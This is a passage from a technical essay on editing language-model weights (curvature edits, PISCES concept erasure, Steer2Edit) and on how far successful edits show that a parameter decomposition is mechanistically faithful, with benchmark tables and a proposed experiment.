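The quotes are the better test because Merullo and colleagues didn't use them to train or tune any of the edits. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed text similar to its training examples, while the other two edits also suppressed a different kind of memorised text.

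The table is weaker evidence for curvature in particular, because the SVD edit did almost as well. Curvature's advantage over SVD was clearer on the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7 per cent of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6 per cent after the SVD edit. BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three methods on that model. Finding the low-curvature parts requires no examples of memorised text, but choosing which layers to edit did require them.

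Each of these edits does some damage to the model. A rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84 corresponds to an increase in cross-entropy of about 0.18, nearly twice the limit that Bushnaq later set for damage to English in the German experiment. The damage also varied widely across tasks. The next table shows how much of its original score the model kept on several kinds of task after the curvature edit.

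| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score barely changed. Among stored facts, accuracy fell most on the rarer kinds. Accuracy on company chief executives dropped by 78 per cent of its original value, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by only a few points.

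Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use. Either would give low average curvature. The edit removes anything that only a few texts depend on, not just memorised passages. Perplexity can easily miss this damage because it is also an average.

A vision experiment separates the two more cleanly, because the memorised items were known in advance. Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter image classifier with random labels on 10 per cent of its training images, which it could fit only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6 per cent of these images. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5 per cent and the true label for 66.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Dropping small singular directions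 removed as many random labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9 per cent).

The language results don't show that the curvature edit removed the memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues varied the positions of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation after the edit rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have fully removed the text, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

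### Concept features inside MLP weights

The curvature edit removes recitation in bulk and can't single out one subject. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method meant to remove everything a model knows about a chosen concept, such as Harry Potter, golf or uranium. PISCES uses an SAE to find the concept in the weights.

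An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one per neuron:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_n w_n

The activations a depend on the input, while the write vectors w are columns of the down-projection matrix. A single write vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting whole neurons would remove too much. PISCES takes an SAE trained on the block's outputs and applies it to each write vector to measure how much of each feature the vector contains. Gur-Arieh and colleagues justify this by noting that the outputs are sums of write vectors, though a single write vector may still differ from anything in the SAE's training data.

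To find features for a concept, PISCES multiplies each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and looks for lists of tokens dominated by that concept. A person then checks the candidates. The edit changes only neurons whose write vectors contain a lot of the chosen feature, and it reverses the feature instead of deleting it. For example, suppose the largest amount of a "golf" feature in any write vector is 5, and an editor changes every vector that contains at least half as much. If a vector contains 4 units and the strength setting is 2, PISCES changes the 4 to −2 × 5 = −10. The SAE then rebuilds the vector from its edited list of features.

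If the SAE rebuilt vectors perfectly, the change for one feature would be a rank-one matrix, like the change in a component edit, with the feature as its write direction and the pattern of edited neurons as its read direction. In practice each rebuilt vector is slightly wrong, so PISCES leaves most neurons unchanged.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, a language model judged the edited model's answers to 50 questions about it. Other questions tested related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, and MMLU tested general knowledge. The baselines included MEMIT, RMU (which fine-tunes the model's internal representations) and ELM (which trains a LoRA). They tried 100 settings for each method on separate validation questions, which is unusually fair to the baselines. Figures in the table are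 percentages of the original model's score.

| Model | Method | Concept (lower is better) | Related subjects | MMLU | Concept after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
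| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

On Gemma, PISCES was about as effective as ELM and did much less damage to performance on related subjects. On Llama, its differences from RMU on the first three measures were well within the margins of error.

PISCES has its clearest advantage on Llama in the last column, which gives the scores after a retraining test like Deeb and Roger's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept that didn't contain the answers. The models edited with RMU, ELM and MEMIT returned to nearly their original scores or higher, while the PISCES model reached only 65.4 per cent. On Gemma, the MEMIT model resisted retraining as well as the PISCES model did, but MEMIT had also badly damaged much of the model, which may have made relearning harder.

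Even so, PISCES doesn't fully erase a concept, since much of the knowledge came back. It edits only MLP matrices, and attention heads may also store some of the knowledge.

Its success also depended on how well the SAE's features matched the concept. Erasure worked better for golf and baseball, which had clearly matching features, than for uranium, which had none. Erasing concepts with many selected features tended to lower MMLU scores more, probably because editing more vectors added more reconstruction error. These patterns are tentative because they come from only eleven concepts.

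### Attention heads and neurons

An editor can use the parts built into the architecture instead of searching for new ones. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats each attention head and each MLP neuron as a part. For a head, the weights W are its slice of the attention output matrix, and for a neuron they are one column of the down-projection. Heads in particular often have several functions, so the method changes only what a head or neuron writes along one chosen direction.

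That direction is a steering vector v. To make one for refusing harmful requests, Sun and colleagues average a block's outputs over refusals and subtract the average over ordinary helpful answers. Instead of adding v to the activations, Steer2Edit changes the weights of each selected head or neuron:

W′ = W + λv̂k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = Wᵀv̂/|Wᵀv̂|

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. This choice of read direction makes the edit a form of rescaling. On any incoming activation h, the part of the output that lies along v̂ becomes

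v̂·W′h = (1 + λ/|Wᵀv̂|)(v̂·Wh)

The head writes more or less along v̂ on the same inputs as before, and the rest of its output doesn't change.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the head's average output. A positive g means that the head usually pushes towards the behaviour. Two settings, ρ and α, control how many heads the edit changes and by how much:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0)/(ρ(1 − α))

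With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a head with g = 0.1 gets no edit because 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.16. A head with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1, one with g = 0.3 gets λ = 3.5, and one with g = −0.2 gets λ = −1.

Sun and colleagues measured each edit's effect on the target behaviour (the attribute) and on unrelated benchmarks (the utility). For the safety edit, the attribute was how often a model refused harmful requests disguised by two kinds of automated attack, and the utility was its average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Editing Llama 2 7B Chat raised the refusal rate from 49.9 to 88.2 per cent but lowered the average accuracy from 35.5 to 28.0 per cent, a drop of about a fifth.

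Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three activation steering methods, each run at many strengths, at equal utility. On average across the models they tested, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2 per cent on safety, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening a model's reasoning. They also checked whether the safety edit just made the model refuse more of everything. When Steer2Edit and steering both refused about 66 per cent of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, Steer2Edit had a 28 per cent higher safety score.

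The truthfulness result is less convincing. The test, TruthfulQA, measures how often a model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. The edit to Llama 3 8B raised this from 40.3 to 53.1 per cent and lowered utility by about three points. But a deliberately altered version of the edit, which spread the change over many more parts, scored 57.95 per cent even though its accuracy on all three utility benchmarks had fallen to zero. A broken model can therefore outscore a working one on this test. Some of the gain from the real edit may come from weakening the model's tendency to favour popular false answers, without making it better at identifying true ones.

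Shortening a model's reasoning also reduced accuracy in some cases. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the edit cut the average length on a set of mathematics problems from 6,675 tokens to about 4,100. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited model answered 44.4 per cent correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent after a milder edit that left the reasoning longer. Sun and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to the original's, which is hard to reconcile with that gap.

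The baselines that didn't use steering were weak. A rank-one LoRA had almost no effect on any of the three behaviours, but it may have needed longer training or a higher learning rate, since rank-one LoRAs changed a model drastically with very little data in the German experiment. *AlphaEdit* also did nothing useful, but Sun and colleagues applied it to a single MLP layer, while their own edit could change heads and neurons throughout the model.

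The edits changed refusal and truthfulness mainly through a small number of attention heads. Reasoning length changed with small edits to many MLP neurons across the layers, and editing only the heads barely affected it. When a behaviour is this spread out, an editor may not find a single neuron to change, though a different decomposition could still group the scattered neurons into fewer parts.

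### Comparing the evidence

Nobody appears to have used both one of these methods and learned parameter components to change the same behaviour in the same model, so we can't tell from their scores whether training a decomposition is worth the extra compute.

| Part | What defines it | Edit | Largest language model | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular direction | Orthogonal factors of a matrix | Subtract it | GPT-2 medium, about 350 million parameters | Other directions in the same head |
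| Curvature component | A pair of eigenvectors, from activations and gradients | Drop those with low average curvature | OLMo-2, 7 billion | BalancedSubnet; dropping small singular directions |
| Concept feature | An SAE feature present in neurons' write vectors | Reverse it in those vectors | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | RMU, ELM, MEMIT, *AlphaEdit* |
| Head or neuron | The model's architecture | Rescale its output along a steering vector | Llama 3, 8 billion (70 billion in an appendix) | Activation steering, full fine-tuning, rank-one LoRA, *AlphaEdit* |

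## What a successful edit shows about the decomposition

Researchers have changed models' behaviour by editing learned subcomponents, singular directions, SAE features and attention heads. These methods divide the same weights in very different ways and can't all have found the model's real mechanisms, so a successful edit can't by itself show that a decomposition has found them. It can still be evidence, but that evidence is weaker the more likely the edit was to succeed with the wrong parts.

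Parameter-faithfulness is too easy to achieve to show that the parts are the model's real mechanisms. Even if U and V were chosen at random, the parts would sum to W, because the Delta component would make up the difference. The claim worth testing is mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the parts match the computations the model performs. Bushnaq and colleagues regard components with all four of VPD's properties as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, if such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

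The argument from editing is that if a component is a real mechanism, changing it should have the predicted effect and no other. An edit that does this doesn't prove that the component is real, because it might have worked even if the component were not a real mechanism.

### How much a success should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × P(success if faithful) / P(success if not faithful)

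The table applies it to an easy test and a demanding one, using invented probabilities.

| Test | Success if faithful | Success if not | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Demanding | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 3 |

Someone who starts at even odds that a decomposition is faithful should be 60 per cent confident if it passes the easy test and about 88 per cent confident if it passes the demanding one. Passing the demanding test is much better evidence, even though a faithful decomposition is more likely to fail it.

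Choosing the best of several attempts can undo this advantage. Suppose an editor runs the demanding test on ten components and reports any success. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 65 per cent of the time with an unfaithful decomposition and almost always with a faithful one. A reported success then multiplies the odds that the decomposition is faithful by only 1.5, the same as for the easy test.

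The published edits avoid the worst of this, but the researchers still hand-picked what to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that handled only emoticons. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only two swaps, but they chose both pairs because the pairs looked promising. The swap involved 4 of the 248 subcomponents in that decomposition, and its success is little evidence about the other 244.

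### Edits that work where nothing was found

ROME, a method for editing stored facts, edits layers chosen by causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can't recall the fact, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Layers with a large effect seem to be where the model stores the fact.

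Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better in layers with stronger tracing effects. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) already knew and applied ROME at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

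Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer except the last, leaving little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the closest equivalent to deleting a component. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that because information builds up gradually across layers, an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the old answer, since the layer could be made to produce the new one either way.

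A comparison with random locations can also mislead. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined a method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method finds the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to each of those heads' outputs. Editing these heads worked far better than editing 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

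The difference between the chosen heads and random heads disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set. Both sets then did about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 matched that fine-tuning. The original comparison had favoured the chosen heads because it used the same activation statistics to choose heads and to build their edits, so a badly chosen head also got a poor edit.

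The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the edit could use information about truthfulness from other heads. Each edit has the same form as a rank-one LoRA, with a read direction and a write direction. Wang and Veitch restricted the write direction to the chosen head, but their formula lets the read direction use all 32 heads in the layer.

This matters for component edits because they leave the read direction unchanged. If a subcomponent's V·x is close to zero at emoticons, only an enormous write vector could make it promote "o" there, and that would disrupt other text. A successful component edit is therefore better evidence about V than a successful head edit is about the head. It is weaker evidence about the original U, especially if the editor replaces U with a vector designed to produce the desired token.

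### Dormant pathways

An edit can also work by creating a route through the model that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ would affect the output but is always zero.

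Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces part of its hidden activation with the matching part from a run on 5, a technique called activation patching. Replacing the part along (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output as it would for an input of 5 because the patch moved the difference between the runs from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, into h₂, which is normally zero. The researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that (1, 1, 0) represents the input.

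Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. It lies in the hidden activation of an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching along it reduced the model's logit preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but by only 13.5 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the down-projection's output. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. They still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

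Rank-one edits can work in the same way, since V can read variation that the original matrix ignored and the new write direction can connect it to the output. A down-projection from 3,072 dimensions to 768 ignores at least 2,304 directions, so V has plenty of such variation to read. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME edits across a range of layers with interventions that depended almost entirely on ignored directions. They suggest that this explains Hase and colleagues' results. They don't consider it a fault in the edits, which are supposed to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

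In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and show that the test for it can give false alarms. In the toy network, patching along h₃ gives the correct output of 5. Removing the part of that direction that the output weights map to zero lowers the output to 1.8, so even the direction that carries the signal fails the test. Wu and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which makes overfitting likely.

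These are good reasons to doubt that dormant pathways often explain published results. The random-weights result is harder to dismiss, because it shows that an intervention can work in a layer that has learned nothing.

The emoticon edit and one of the two swapped pairs change down-projection matrices, so this problem could affect them. VPD gives some protection because, if one subcomponent reads a direction that W maps to zero, the others have to cancel its contribution, and random masks disrupt that cancellation during training. An editor can also remove the part of V that W maps to zero and repeat the edit. If the edit still works, it doesn't depend on a dormant pathway. If it stops working, the result is ambiguous, as Wu and colleagues' example shows.

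### What training already guarantees

Testing a deletion largely measures the decomposition's training objective again on new text, which makes a clean result less impressive. VPD already penalises damage from removing a subcomponent where its causal importance is zero, and the importance penalty should leave importance high only where removal does damage. If training goes well, deleting a subcomponent should therefore change the predictions where it is important and do little elsewhere.

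Some decompositions fail this test, including the naive decomposition of the two import lines. tPD uses a second stream of text to prevent such failures, so its clean deletions mainly show that the training worked.

Edits test the decomposition more when they go beyond what the masks do in training. The masks only multiply a subcomponent by a number between 0 and 1, and never change the direction in which it writes.

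| Edit | Does training cover it? | What a faithful component predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or weaken | Yes | The behaviour fades |
| Amplify | No | The behaviour gets stronger, at least at first |
| Invert | No | The behaviour reverses |
| Replace the write direction | No | A chosen new behaviour appears on the same inputs |

The change at the edited matrix is d(V·x) in every case. This follows from simple algebra for any U and V, so only the response of the later layers is uncertain. A successful edit outside the range used in training shows that those layers respond as expected there.

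The prediction also has to be unlikely to come true by accident, so being outside the range isn't enough. The German experiment inverted a component to make the model worse at German, but many kinds of damage would do that. The model's French and Spanish survived, which is much better evidence, but the damage to its Italian counts against the component's label.

The import swap tested a more specific prediction. The edit had to swap the two completions without changing the model's predictions of the same abbreviations elsewhere, which few edits would do by chance.

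A successful swap doesn't show that each subcomponent is a single mechanism. tPD can merge two mechanisms into one subcomponent if they always occur together on the target text, and swapping merged subcomponents could work just as well. The result mainly supports the narrower claims that the read directions distinguish the import lines and that the write directions carry information that later layers turn into the right abbreviation. If the same swap also worked with the naive decomposition, it would be poor evidence for tPD.

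### Evidence that doesn't come from edits

A decomposition must reproduce the model's output, but doing so proves little. The lookup table described earlier, which has one component per training text, reproduces the output perfectly. It fails only when the test leaves unneeded components on.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that this requirement would allow explanations of single texts to be combined into an explanation of the whole model. If S₁ is the set of components needed for one text and S₂ the set needed for another, a model containing both sets should still give the right output on each text. In the lookup table, the component for the second text corrupts the output on the first. An editor needs the same property, because a component that looked understandable on one text has to behave the same way when other components are active.

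VPD's published decomposition has this property only partly. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model when an adversary searches for the most damaging ablations of supposedly unneeded parts.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model gives a token a probability of 1, a KL divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model gives that token a probability of about 0.44. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. The masked model at 160 steps is therefore far worse than a uniform one, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

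Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness to ablation isn't desirable, because an unrestricted adversary can exploit the small amounts of noise that unused parts always add. They suggest asking which ablations people will actually make. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology is very unlikely to accidentally choose a combination of ablations tuned to the noise in an unrelated text. They accept that a decomposition that ignores this noise is only "mostly" faithful. They also say that their own decomposition is less robust than they would like and that much higher robustness is probably achievable.

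Their argument is reasonable for small edits, which are nothing like the adversary's combinations, but it doesn't fully explain the table. The evaluation already limits how far the adversary can exploit noise, by making it use the same settings on all 128 texts in a batch. The adversary may still be fitting noise, though, because it can adjust at least 39,000 numbers and the batch has only 65,536 tokens. Applying the worst settings from one batch to a new batch would help to settle this, since similar damage there would mean the fault is systematic.

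A different comparison is more favourable to VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to replace all four of the model's MLP blocks. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, the best result was a cross-entropy increase of 0.18. When each received activations already altered by earlier replacements, the increase was about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both cases. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to work together under particular conditions, while VPD's parts behave more like the original MLPs. However, VPD's training randomly masks different groups of matrices, which prepares it for this test.

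Agreement between runs may also be a sign of faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model with different random seeds and matched each vector to its closest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 for both before training. The agreement is clearly better than chance but far from close. If an activation points exactly along one run's V, the matching V from the other run responds about half as strongly on average. The same edit could therefore have noticeably different effects depending on the seed.

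Better agreement wouldn't prove faithfulness either. Transcoders scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way, even though they handled altered inputs very badly when trained on the model's predictions. Singular value decomposition has no random seed, so it normally gives the same directions every time, but those directions can mix unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give these scores. They think many different decompositions may all be mechanistically faithful.

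Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether tPD gives consistent results when one set of target text contains another. They ran it on the 67-million-parameter model, targeting the numpy line, the pandas line, and both together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint run, 69 closely matched one from a single-line run. Of those 69, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run, and 32 both. We would expect this if the joint run had found the same mechanisms as the separate runs.

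Vigouroux and Sharkey also found that two joint runs with different seeds agreed strongly, particularly on the read directions. The narrow target text probably makes this easier, because the two import lines give a matrix that reads the residual stream only five different activations. If the read directions lay entirely within the five dimensions spanned by those activations, two random ones would have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.38, compared with 0.03 in the full 768 dimensions. Their baseline was an untrained decomposition, which doesn't account for this.

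All the runs also share the same training losses, so a bias in those losses could produce the same wrong decomposition each time. The consistency checks used the 4-layer model, but the successful swap was made in the 12-layer model, so the two kinds of evidence don't directly support each other.

### What a failed edit shows

Under the invented figures above, failing the easy test should reduce confidence more than failing the demanding one. A faithful component should nearly always pass an easy test, but a demanding edit can fail for reasons unrelated to the decomposition.

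If deleting a component has no effect, the component could still be exactly what the decomposition claims, because a backup may be doing the same job. Repeating the deletion in a reduced model sometimes reveals this.

If a large edit produces strange output, it may have pushed the activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. A simple check is to repeat the edit at several strengths. If a small edit moves the predictions in the expected direction and only a large one produces strange output, the component is probably not the cause.

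The edit may also be badly designed. A write direction with the wrong sign would suppress the token it was meant to promote, even if the decomposition were perfect. The write direction in the emoticon edit was only a first attempt, so the gap between that edit and the larger LoRAs is weak evidence against the subcomponent.

Side effects of deleting a component are harder to excuse on tokens where its causal importance is zero, because training was supposed to prevent them there. VPD's poor scores in the larger models are a failure of this kind, since deleting its chosen components was no more targeted than deleting random ones. This is strong evidence against those particular decompositions but weaker evidence against VPD as a method, because a better-tuned run might have produced different components.

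### An experiment that would tell them apart

A good experiment would make the same edits with a decomposition that is deliberately wrong but hard to distinguish from the original by other means. There is a simple way to make one. Take two subcomponents of the same matrix that the model needs on nearly the same tokens, and mix them using two numbers a and b with a² + b² = 1:

(aU₁ + bU₂)(aV₁ + bV₂)ᵀ + (aU₂ − bU₁)(aV₂ − bV₁)ᵀ = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ

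The new pair has exactly the same sum as the old one, so the decomposition stays parameter-faithful. With a and b both about 0.71, each new subcomponent is an equal mixture of the two jobs. The model still needs both subcomponents on nearly the same tokens, so reconstruction should hardly change. Deleting either subcomponent should still affect those tokens and few others, so the mixed pair would probably pass a deletion test, but an edit meant to rewrite one job and preserve the other should fail.

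The experimenter could start with a toy network whose mechanisms are known and make the same kinds of edit with the correct components and with the mixed ones. The two measured success rates would replace the invented 0.7 and 0.1.

In the 67-million-parameter model, the experimenter would then draw 20 suitable pairs at random, instead of choosing the ones with the clearest labels. For each pair, they would write down in advance which job to change, which token should become likely, and which predictions should stay the same. They would make every edit in four ways:

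- with the original subcomponent
- with the mixed version
- with the closest match from a run with another seed
- with a random living subcomponent of the same matrix.

To avoid the problem that Wang and Veitch found, the experimenter would keep each version's own read direction and train to find the best write direction for it, using the same text and the same amount of computation for every version. The experimenter would then compare the versions' side effects on new text at equal on-target strength.

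If the original subcomponents succeeded in 14 of 20 cases and the mixed ones in 2, that would be strong evidence that the decomposition had separated the jobs correctly. If the mixed ones did equally well, the edits would provide almost no evidence about faithfulness, however clean they looked. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a model can have many faithful decompositions. The matches from the other seed would support this if they worked as well as the originals despite pointing in noticeably different directions.
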